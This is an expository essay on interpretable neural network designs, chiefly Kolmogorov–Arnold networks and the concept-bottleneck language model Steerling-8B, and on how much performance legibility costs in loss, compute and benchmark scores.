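In a network divided into experts, each connection is still a single number, which means little without the thousands of others around it. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection carries a learned function of one variable, which a person can plot and sometimes recognise as a sine or a parabola. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the modern form of the design in *KAN*. Two of them, Liu and Tegmark, had also worked on the brain-inspired training that splits small networks into modules.

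### The theorem behind the name

In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables can't be built out of continuous functions of two. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved him wrong in 1957. Their representation theorem covers any continuous function f of n variables that each lie between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum over q from 1 to 2n + 1 of Φ_q( φ_q,1(x₁) + … + φ_q,n(xₙ) )

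Each inner function φ and each outer function Φ takes a single number as input, so only addition combines the variables. A function of two variables needs at most five outer functions and ten inner ones.

Addition and one-variable functions are enough to multiply two positive numbers, because xy = exp(ln x + ln y). For 2 and 3, the inner function, ln, gives about 0.69 and 1.10, the sum is about 1.79, and the outer function, exp, turns that into 6.

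The theorem guarantees that such functions exist, but not that they are easy to learn. In Kolmogorov's proof, the inner functions are the same for every f and so jagged that they have no slope anywhere. Later mathematicians proved that no smooth set of inner functions could replace them. This was discouraging because neural network training follows slopes. A 1989 paper by Girosi and Poggio is subtitled "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant" (cited in *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2025).

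Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving up the guarantee. They reasoned that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a simple structure, so a network of smooth functions should often approximate them well. The result is only inspired by the theorem, as Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, first posted in October 2025. A KAN learns smooth inner functions from data. It can have any width and any number of layers, whereas the theorem describes exactly two layers of functions.

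### Curves in place of weights

Each unit in a KAN layer adds up what arrives and does nothing else:

output j = φ_j,1(x₁) + φ_j,2(x₂) + … + φ_j,n(xₙ)

All the learning happens in the functions on the connections. In the original design, each one has two parts:

φ(x) = w_b × SiLU(x) + w_s × (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second part is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. Each B is a fixed bump that is nonzero only over a short stretch of the input range, and training adjusts the coefficient c that scales its height. Raising c₂ lifts the curve only around the second bump. The number of intervals the range is divided into, called the grid size, limits how much detail the curve can have.

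These curves take many more parameters than single weights do. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, give the counts for one layer with grid size G and polynomial pieces of degree K:

MLP layer: inputs × outputs + outputs

KAN layer: inputs × outputs × (G + K + 3) + outputs

With 100 inputs, 100 outputs, G = 5 and K = 3, the MLP layer has 10,100 parameters and the KAN layer has 110,100. By their formula for arithmetic operations, the KAN layer does about 130 times as much computation. A KAN layer with about as many parameters as the MLP layer could have only 30 inputs and 30 outputs, so KANs can save parameters only if they need far fewer units.

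An MLP can compute anything a KAN can. Noorizadegan and colleagues cite a proof that an MLP with a suitable activation function can exactly reproduce any KAN whose curves are pure splines, though the MLP may have to be much wider. For a KAN with layers of 10 units and the same G and K, the proof uses an MLP 1,200 units wide. If KANs are more legible, it must be because of how they arrange the computation.

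### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues demonstrate how to read a KAN, using data from a known formula, exp(sin(πx) + y²). They imagine a user who sees only the data and wants to find the formula. The user starts with a network of two inputs, five units in the middle and one output, which has 15 curves.

1. **Sparsify.** Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the curves. One part of the penalty is the total size of the curves, where a curve's size is its average absolute output. The other part is their entropy, which is lower when a few curves account for most of the total. Two curves of equal size have an entropy of 0.69, while two that make up 90% and 10% of the total have an entropy of 0.33.
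2. **Prune.** The software removes a middle unit if all its incoming curves or all its outgoing curves have a size below 0.01. Here it removes four of the five units and leaves three curves.
3. **Plot and replace.** The curve from x looks like a sine, the curve from y like a parabola and the last one like an exponential. The user replaces each with the function it resembles. Since a learned curve may be a stretched or shifted copy, the software fits four numbers so that the curve is close to c × f(ax + b) + d.
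4. **Train again.** Only those fitted numbers are left to adjust. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the software prints 1.0 × exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

For x = 0.5 and y = 1, the two inner curves each give 1, the middle unit adds them to get 2, and the last curve gives exp(2), or 7.39. Once formulas replace the curves, no other part of the trained model is left to interpret, so this is as legible as a neural network can be. If the user doesn't recognise a curve, the software can suggest candidate formulas.

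The method works less well if the reader doesn't know the relevant concept. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on Einstein's rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. They expected it to need five layers to handle the products and the division. Pruning left only two, because the rule can also be written as tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities add. A reader who knew about rapidity could see why two layers are enough, but other readers would see only unexplained curves. Liu and colleagues concede that such compact solutions can make interpretation harder.

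A KAN can also compute the same function in more than one way. Their KAN learned to multiply using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), but logarithms would have worked just as well for positive numbers. Noorizadegan and colleagues point out that in KANs with hidden layers, many different parameter settings give the same overall function. The curves therefore show how one trained network gets its answer, and another network trained on the same task may get it differently.

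### What the first KANs achieved

The 2024 results that attracted the most attention were about accuracy. On an equation from physics, a KAN with about 100 parameters had one-hundredth the error of an MLP with about 10,000. Liu and colleagues noted that the KANs typically took ten times as long to train, and that the equation's correct solution was a short formula, which may have favoured the KAN. On a collection of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two designs did about equally well.

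The KAN paper's best-known example was a problem in knot theory, predicting a whole number called a knot's signature from 17 other properties of the knot. Google DeepMind had trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters that was right 78.0% of the time. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6%. Soon after the paper appeared, another lab found that an MLP with only 60 parameters could reach 80%, so most of the reduction in parameters was possible because the problem was easier than it had seemed.

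The knot formulas are more informative about legibility. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had found a short formula, one product divided by a sum of two squares, that predicts a knot's signature with 83.1% accuracy. The most accurate formula read from a KAN scored 84.0%, but it nests sines, tangents and exponentials inside one another and has more than 20 fitted constants, so it's hard to see what anyone would learn from it. The method produced a readable formula only when Liu and colleagues specified a ratio of two polynomials. That formula is close to the mathematicians' and scored 82.8%.

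### Comparisons on equal terms

Yu and colleagues trained small KANs and MLPs on 28 datasets and compared them at equal numbers of parameters:

| Data | Datasets | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical formulas | 8 | KAN on 7 |
| Images | 8 | MLP on all 8 |
| Audio | 2 | MLP on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP on one, no clear winner on the other |
| Other classification data | 8 | MLP on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |

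Even the advantage of KANs on formulas mostly disappeared when the networks were matched by amount of arithmetic instead. KANs then did better on two of the eight formulas and worse on one.

They also gave the MLPs spline activation functions, and these MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula. In tests on four other datasets, it made little difference whether every connection had its own curve or only the layer's inputs or outputs did. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 connections, so a designer who put curves only on the outputs might get the same accuracy with 100 curves to read instead of 10,000. However, the network would again have ordinary weights between the curves.

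Liu and colleagues had suggested that KANs could learn new things without forgetting old ones, because each bump in a spline affects only a short stretch of the curve. A KAN did this with five peaks of a one-variable function, learned one after another. Yu and colleagues then taught networks to recognize handwritten digits in three stages: 0 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 9. Afterwards the KANs got none of the first two groups right, while an MLP of the same size still got 74% and 65%. A local change to one curve can affect the network's answers on almost any input, which matters to anyone who hopes to edit a KAN one curve at a time.

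Later comparisons are more mixed. Noorizadegan and colleagues collected several dozen results on fitting functions and solving equations. KANs usually matched or beat MLPs in accuracy, though most KANs were slower per training step. But these comparisons used plain MLPs, and Noorizadegan's group notes that studies designed to be fair often contradict one another.

*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (November 2026) shows how much a KAN's advantage can depend on the MLP it is compared with. In this physics benchmark, networks search for the lowest energy they can find. The KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings. With a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, the MLP came within 0.0001 of the KAN, and which was ahead depended on whether the limit was set in passes through the data or in seconds.

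Two studies from summer 2026 reached opposite results on other data. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets, which conflicts with the last row of the table above. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, but the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.

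Jacobs, Schultz and Morgan (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction*, compared KANs with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and are a tougher standard for small datasets. Across 33 properties of materials, untuned KANs did worse than random forests on about 35%, about as well on 60% and better on 5%. Training failed on two properties. Tuning the KANs' layout typically reduced their errors by 10–20%, which made them about as accurate as random forests on average.

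One of those properties is probably the best practical case for KANs so far. Radiation gradually makes the steel of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel brittle, and engineers predict the effect from the steel's composition and the reactor's operating conditions. The industry's standard formula has 26 fitted parameters and took experts years to develop. Its typical error on data from reactors in service is 13.4 °C. Jacobs and colleagues fitted a KAN with 18 curves and 48 parameters to the same data in hours, with an error of 12.7 °C. They then pruned it and replaced the curves with simple functions, which gave a formula with 22 parameters and an error of 14.4 °C. This last step towards legibility increased the error by about 13%. These errors are for the data used in the fit, and the team says it hasn't tested whether the formula holds up in conditions that matter for safety.

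The steel model is easier to read because every input is a quantity an engineer already understands. *Explainability by Design* (Pham, Chhibber and Kinnunen, 2026) also gives its KAN understandable inputs, for the harder problem of identifying which of 17 systems produced a fake voice recording. A speech network first estimates which components the system used, such as a particular waveform generator. A small KAN then connects each component only to the systems known to use it. It reached 99.64% accuracy, averaged over the systems. The KAN is readable because its inputs have names and its connections are few, but the speech network that estimates the components is an ordinary one.

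### 884,736 curves in a small language model

A language model has neither advantage. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, built one with a KAN layer in place of each MLP block and examined every curve. The model has six layers, a residual stream of 384 channels and about 10 million parameters, and was trained on 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that plays a fish. Each KAN layer has one curve for each pair of input and output channels, which makes 384 × 384, or 147,456, curves per layer and 884,736 in all.

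To measure how far a curve is from a straight line, they used

nonlinearity = size of (curve − best straight line) / size of curve

Curves above 0.1 counted as clearly nonlinear, and 87.8% qualified. Only 0.4% were inactive, with output close to zero throughout. A control experiment found that this nonlinearity does not show that nearly every connection had learned something interesting. On BabyLM, a standard set of about 10 million words that includes speech to children, 88.4% of the curves in trained KANs were nonlinear, compared with 88.7% in a KAN with random parameters.

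Training made the curves simpler. Alves and Vicente took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to fit each with one of six simple functions. They got a nearly perfect fit for 93.3%, compared with about 63% in an untrained model. Most of the fits were cubic polynomials. A cubic can approximate almost any gentle curve over a limited range, so a good fit doesn't mean the model has learned a cubic law.

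The simplicity also depended on the grid. The main model has a grid size of 2, so every curve is a mixture of the same six basic shapes. With finer grids, the curves had room to become complicated, and they did:

| Grid size | Loss | Active curves that a simple function fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |

The coarsest grid had both the lowest loss and the simplest curves, so there was no reason to use more complicated ones in this model. But much of the apparent legibility came from the grid being too coarse to allow complicated curves.

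Ranking the curves by activity was useful for pruning. Removing the least active 20–25% raised the loss by less than 0.005, while removing curves at random raised it much more. But an ordinary MLP tolerated pruning almost as well. Removing 30% of the curves from the KAN raised its loss by 0.008, and removing 30% of the neurons from the MLP raised its loss by 0.011.

To test whether KANs predict text as well as MLPs do, Alves and Vicente trained four kinds of model on BabyLM, ten times each from different random starting points. Two used ordinary blocks (a standard MLP and a common variant called SwiGLU), and two used blocks from the KAN family. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 59,875 sentence pairs in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50%, and the four averages all fell between 62.4% and 63.1%. The best KAN variant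 beat the standard MLP by 0.7 points, but the MLP scored highest on a supplementary set of sentences. On a test of world knowledge, every model scored at chance.

This tie is limited evidence about legible KANs. The two KAN variants that kept up use dense weight matrices like an MLP's and share their learned functions among groups of channels, rather than having a separate curve on every connection. The spline KAN, the kind whose curves Alves and Vicente examined, scored only about 59%. On the fish exchanges it also had a higher loss than the MLP (0.288 against 0.277) and took twice as long to generate text, although it had about 15% fewer parameters.

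Larger models did no better. With about 125 million parameters, a version that puts a tiny network on each connection had a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.58 for an MLP. At 286 million parameters, the better of two models with shared functions still did worse than a SwiGLU model after equal training, and it processed a little over half as many tokens per second. Each result comes from a single run, so better settings might narrow the gaps.

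Even if a spline KAN matched an MLP's performance, a person would struggle to read it. Looking at all 884,736 curves for ten seconds each would take nearly 2,500 hours. Each output of a layer is the sum of 384 curves, so recognising one as a cubic explains very little about the total. Alves and Vicente therefore present their method as a way to audit the curves, and say that claims about circuits would need separate experiments.

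A deeper problem is that the plots' axes may have no clear meaning. In the steel model, a curve might show how the predicted damage rises with one ingredient of the steel. In the language model, it shows how channel 12 affects channel 305, and nothing in the design gives either channel a meaning. Superposition, where several concepts share a channel, can make this worse, because the plot of a curve that starts at such a channel can't show which of those concepts a text contains. To interpret the curve, a person would first have to work out what the channels represent, as with an ordinary network.

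## Can a language model route its predictions through named concepts?

In a concept bottleneck, people choose what some of the units mean before training begins. The original design, from 2020, has two stages. The first estimates how strongly each named concept applies to the input, and the second predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A model that identifies birds might estimate 0.9 for "red wings" and 0.1 for "hooked beak". Someone who sees that the wings are brown can correct the first number, which changes the prediction.

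In their survey of legible designs, Gao and colleagues note that a bottleneck of named concepts often lowers accuracy, because it discards useful information that the concepts don't cover. Later designs add a side channel for that information, so part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts. CB-LLM, a language model with such a side channel, is also trained to keep information about the named concepts out of it.

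The largest language model with a concept bottleneck is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it and how much performance it lost by being legible. They work for Guide Labs, whose product is a platform that runs on the model. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, offered the platform by invitation as a research preview. Guide Labs therefore has a commercial interest in showing that a model can be legible without losing much performance.

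### Adding up the concepts

Steerling-8B generates text by masked diffusion. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about, instead of writing from left to right. One reason for using this method is that the model learns to handle masked tokens during training, so researchers can mask a word in the prompt to measure its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

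The transformer has 32 layers and produces a vector at each position. An ordinary model sends this vector straight to the output layer, but Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

vector = named concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones, whose meanings emerge during training. Each has a learned direction, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts can be active at a position. The residual is the rest of the vector.

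Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of each possible token (its logit) divides in the same way:

logit of y = sum of kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + sum of uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here k and u are the activations of named and unlabelled concepts, K and U are their directions, ε is the residual and W_y is the output layer's row of weights for token y. Some invented numbers for "The judge adjourned the" show how this works:

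| Contribution | "trial" | "game" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal proceedings, activation 0.9 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × −1.0 = −0.9 |
| Sport, activation 0.1 | 0.1 × −1.0 = −0.1 | 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.4 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Logit | 4.5 | 1.8 |

If these were the only two candidates, "trial" would have a probability of 94%. Setting the legal concept to zero changes the logits to 1.8 and 2.7, and the probability drops to 29%. A person can calculate this without running the model again. The residual has to stay fixed, because recomputing it as "whatever remains" would add the legal concept's contribution back.

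The three parts always add up to the original vector, so this bottleneck doesn't block any information. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training so that the model relies on it less. A prediction's readability depends on how much the named concepts contribute to it.

### The share that has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a logit by adding the named and unlabelled totals, then dividing by the sum of those totals and the residual, ignoring signs throughout. For "trial", that gives (2.6 + 1.4) / 4.5, or 89%. In the real model, the concepts' share averages 87.6%, rising to 89.3% after further training to follow instructions, and the residual supplies the rest.

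These figures combine named and unlabelled concepts, and the team doesn't report the two separately. In the example, the share would still be 89% if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unlabelled ones 3.9. The share that passes through named concepts alone, which matters most for legibility, is therefore unknown.

Concepts can also supply a large share of a token's logit while having little effect on which token scores higher. In the example, the unlabelled concepts add 1.4 to one candidate's logit and 1.5 to the other's, so they supply almost a third of the first logit but change the gap between the two by only 0.1.

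After training, people have to work out what the unlabelled concepts mean, as they do with sparse autoencoder features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives some clear examples, including concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.

The evidence on whether the model needs its residual is mixed. Guide Labs reported in *Steerling-8B* (2026), its announcement of the model, that removing the residual from the finished network had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model without a residual, it did clearly worse. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing would score 25%.

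Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) found in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that an earlier version of the design, which had no residual, was almost as accurate as ordinary models. The later models may need a residual because they compress the unlabelled concepts to save memory. The compressed form lets the sum of these concepts vary in only 256 directions, compared with 2,304 for the full vector in the 1.5-billion-weight model, so the residual has more to carry. In a separate test, this compression lowered the concepts' share of the logit from about 90% to 80%.

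### Do the names fit?

More than a trillion tokens of text is too much to label by hand, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the remaining groups, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training set.

The labels apply to passages of roughly 150 tokens or more, without saying which words express the concept. During training, the model estimates a probability at each token, and the method combines them into the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

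passage probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If a concept had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens, its combined probability would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.64. The model can therefore satisfy a label by activating the concept at any one token.

To check the names, the team showed people words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. For 34 concepts, people rated from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text, but the model's own concepts could still mean something else.

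In a more direct test, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens its direction favours most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that some tokens are relevant but many are off topic, and 4 means that most are relevant.

The model's loss on detecting named concepts is 0.002, but passages have about eight labels on average, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would do about as well. More informatively, Guide Labs found that a passage containing a concept scores higher for that concept than a passage without it 96.2% of the time.

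A concept can also carry information that its name leaves out, a problem called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Researchers could still calculate its effect on the logit exactly, but the name would mislead anyone who wanted to edit the concept.

Learning to predict text seems to encourage this, so the team often replaced the model's concept estimates with the correct labels during training. In a small test, the match between names and favoured tokens was about 2.6 when the team phased out these replacements early, and 3.7 when half of them continued. For the 8B model, the team kept half throughout the main training and phased them out only in a final stage, and the match did not weaken.

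The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The decomposition answers part of this objection, since changing an activation while holding the residual fixed does change the logits. But it can't rule out leakage or show how the model computed the activation.

The design's main limit is that the concept module reads a vector the transformer has already computed, and the 32 layers below it are as opaque as any other transformer layers. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. If the model answered an arithmetic question with 42, an active concept for arithmetic could help explain why it wrote a number, but not how it calculated 42.

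### Steering with a concept

The concept directions also give people a way to control the text. To make the model write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the vector at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. Concepts differ in how strongly they affect the output, so the method adjusts the strength for each one:

strength = target / largest logit increase per unit of the direction

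If the target logit increase is 10 and one unit of the direction adds 0.5 to the logit of the token it raises most, the strength is 20. Adding a direction is less transparent than editing a term in the logit, because the direction passes through opaque layers before it reaches the concept module.

The team tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

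| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the final training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows use the same version of the model. About a third of the concepts in that version never became active in the concept module, however strongly the researchers steered. They therefore used part of the final training stage to teach the model to respond when they added a concept's direction. Steering then expressed the concepts more clearly, but its combined score only matched that of a simple prompt on the earlier version.

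Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the logits to suppress it unexpectedly made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The concept had been lowering those words' logits, so subtracting its contribution raised them. The team now subtracts only the contributions that raise a token's logit. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes suppression as a way to fix harmful outputs, such as instructions for explosive devices.

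Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it is only indirect evidence about whether an AI could rewrite such a model.

### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", and a later study by Madsen and colleagues makes a similar claim. The later study trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, for a total of four families. For each family, it used four computing budgets and trained four to six model sizes on each budget, giving the larger models fewer tokens. Plotting loss against size for each budget gives a U-shaped curve whose lowest point marks the best size. This is called an IsoFLOP sweep because all the models on a curve are trained with the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

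The compute budgets listed for the sweeps run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude. Within any one family, the factor is at most 31.

They conclude that the concept module causes a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty. However, the offset they describe is in the exponents of the fitted scaling laws, which say how quickly the loss falls as compute increases:

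| Family | Exponent | Fall in loss with 10 times the compute | Fitted loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The models with concepts improve faster than those without, so their disadvantage shrinks over the tested range. If the penalty were a constant percentage of the loss, the exponents with and without concepts would be equal. The shrinking disadvantage is evidence against a growing penalty, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is or where it would settle. The team plots the losses of all four families but doesn't give a number for the gap at equal compute.

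Much of the faster improvement probably comes from the concept module taking up a smaller share of the weights in larger models. Every model uses the same list of concepts, so the module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model, 12% at 1.5 billion parameters and 4% at 8 billion. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and makes the trend look steeper.

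The 4% figure also depends on keeping the list short. At the 8B model's width, each named concept takes 8,192 weights, so the whole list takes about 276 million. The team hopes to reach millions of concepts. A million named concepts would take 8.2 billion weights, about as many as all of Steerling-8B, unless the team compressed them as it did the unlabelled ones.

The loss floors in the table are the levels that the fitted curves would approach with unlimited data and model size. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the fits don't reliably show what happens at large scale. Taken literally, the floors imply that the concept module would eventually improve predictions, which is implausible because an unlimited ordinary network could learn to do anything the constrained one does.

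Steerling-8B provides one test of these fits at larger scale, with about 250 times the compute of the largest budget in the sweeps. The fit with a loss floor predicted a loss of 2.61, and a simpler fit without a floor predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72, which corresponds to about 12% higher perplexity than the first fit predicted. That forecast was fairly good for such a long extrapolation, especially since the 8B model also trained on code, mathematics and synthetic text that the sweeps left out. But it covers only models with concepts, so it doesn't measure the penalty for using them. That would require an 8B model trained on the same data without the module, and the team doesn't report one.

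The measures of legibility also improved with compute in the sweeps. At 8B, the concepts' share of the logit was a little below the 91.5% that the trend predicted.

### Benchmarks against other open models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first column of scores shows each model's average over seven benchmarks. The second shows its average over six benchmarks, some of them different, after it was trained to follow instructions.

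| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the other models average 57.8 and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, close to the 10% that the team gives. After instruction training, the others average 45.4 and the gap grows to 26%. The team still calls Steerling-8B competitive for the compute it used, and the model beats LLaMA2 in both comparisons.

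Other differences between the models make it hard to say how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Steerling-8B had less compute, and its developers made mistakes unrelated to the concept module, masking too many tokens late in the main training and including too little mathematics and code. Correcting these mistakes in the final stage raised its score from 29.8% to 46.4% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and from 14.0% to 44.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

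In a smaller comparison by a separate group, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) report in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that their concept-based language models matched equivalent opaque ones. They attribute the usual trade-off between legibility and performance to poor design. Their work isn't entirely independent of the Steerling-8B study, because Barbiero commented on a draft of that study.

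Barbiero and colleagues also set a stricter standard, with three conditions. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the reader, only the concepts may affect the prediction, and they must combine in a way simple enough for that reader to follow. Steerling-8B doesn't meet the second condition, because its residual also affects the prediction. Whether it meets the third depends on the reader, who in this theory can be another AI. A program could easily check a sum of up to 160 concepts for every token, but that is a lot for a person to check.

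## How much performance does legibility cost?

Guide Labs reported the penalty for Steerling-8B as a gap in benchmark scores, while Gao and colleagues reported theirs in computing power, so nobody can rank the two figures directly. Researchers can measure the extra loss at equal compute, the extra compute needed to reach equal loss, or the gap on a benchmark. The choice matters a lot. Takahashi and colleagues' largest TopK model, which keeps at most 64 values in the output of most layers, looks very different on each measure:

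| Measure | Penalty against a dense model |
|---|---|
| Extra loss at equal compute | 10% (2.45 instead of 2.23) |
| Extra compute at equal loss | More than 3 times |
| Benchmark gap | 31.5 points on a science test, or 81% of the dense model's lead over guessing |

The losses here are the logarithms of the models' perplexities. The compute figure is a rough lower bound. A dense model with a third as many layers as the TopK model still had a lower loss, so the TopK design would need more than three times the compute to match the dense model.

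A small rise in loss can stand for a lot of compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the ordinary left-to-right models that Madsen and colleagues trained, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 12.9%. At that rate,

extra compute = (loss ratio)^(1/0.06)

so a loss 10% higher is worth about 4.9 times the compute. In the other direction, a design that needs 100 times the compute has a loss about 32% higher than a dense model with the same budget. Benchmarks can exaggerate a gap, as the science test may do here, or hide it. If a test is so hard that both models guess, the gap is zero.

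Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should adopt loss as a common measure of progress. This requires some care because, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), models that split text into tokens differently get different scores. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 240, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 100, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.4.

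Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but not how much it will gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. That gain can be large. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A legible model could therefore match a dense one in loss but fall behind it after reinforcement learning, if its design made that training less effective or more expensive.

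### Does there have to be a trade-off?

Dense training could in principle produce any weight-sparse network, so the best sparse network of a given size can't outperform the best dense one. But the two could perform equally well, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for many problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and criminal records. For example, the commercial system COMPAS uses more than 100 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate on data from Florida.

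Rudin's explanation is that many different models fit such data almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. As a quick check, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) suggest in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* running very different learning algorithms on the dataset. If their accuracy is similar, the set of good models is probably large and worth searching for a simple one. Rudin adds that people who understand a model can spot and fix errors in their data, which may make the readable model more accurate in the end.

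Language would probably fail that check. Different kinds of language model have had very different losses, and loss keeps falling as models grow, so there is no sign that a small, simple model would do nearly as well. The copper content of steel is meaningful to an engineer by itself, but a token such as "bank" means little without context, so a language model also has to build its own features from raw text. Superposition also lets a dense model use fewer units than a design that prevents it.

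This evidence doesn't prove that a legible language model must perform worse. Barbiero and colleagues blame the usual trade-off on poor design, and Rudin thinks legible models may match opaque ones even on images, where a network also has to build its own features. Both sides may be partly right because they measure different things. Gao and colleagues found that widening a weight-sparse model improves both its loss and its legibility, so a developer with unlimited compute might not have to sacrifice performance or legibility. Other developers would have to use more compute to avoid a worse loss.

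### Why scattered zeros save so little

Weight-sparse models have the largest penalty reported for any of these designs. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar capability. This seems odd because up to 999 of every 1,000 weights in a weight-sparse model are zero, and multiplying by zero takes no work in principle.

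The problem starts with how graphics processors do arithmetic. They do most of it in tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. The numbers in each block are next to each other in the chip's main memory, so the chip can copy the block quickly in one piece. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its tensor cores, compared with about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip.

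A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero and those weights are placed at random, the block has about 33 of them, and the chance that it has none is about one in 170 trillion. The chip therefore can't skip any blocks and multiplies all the zeros.

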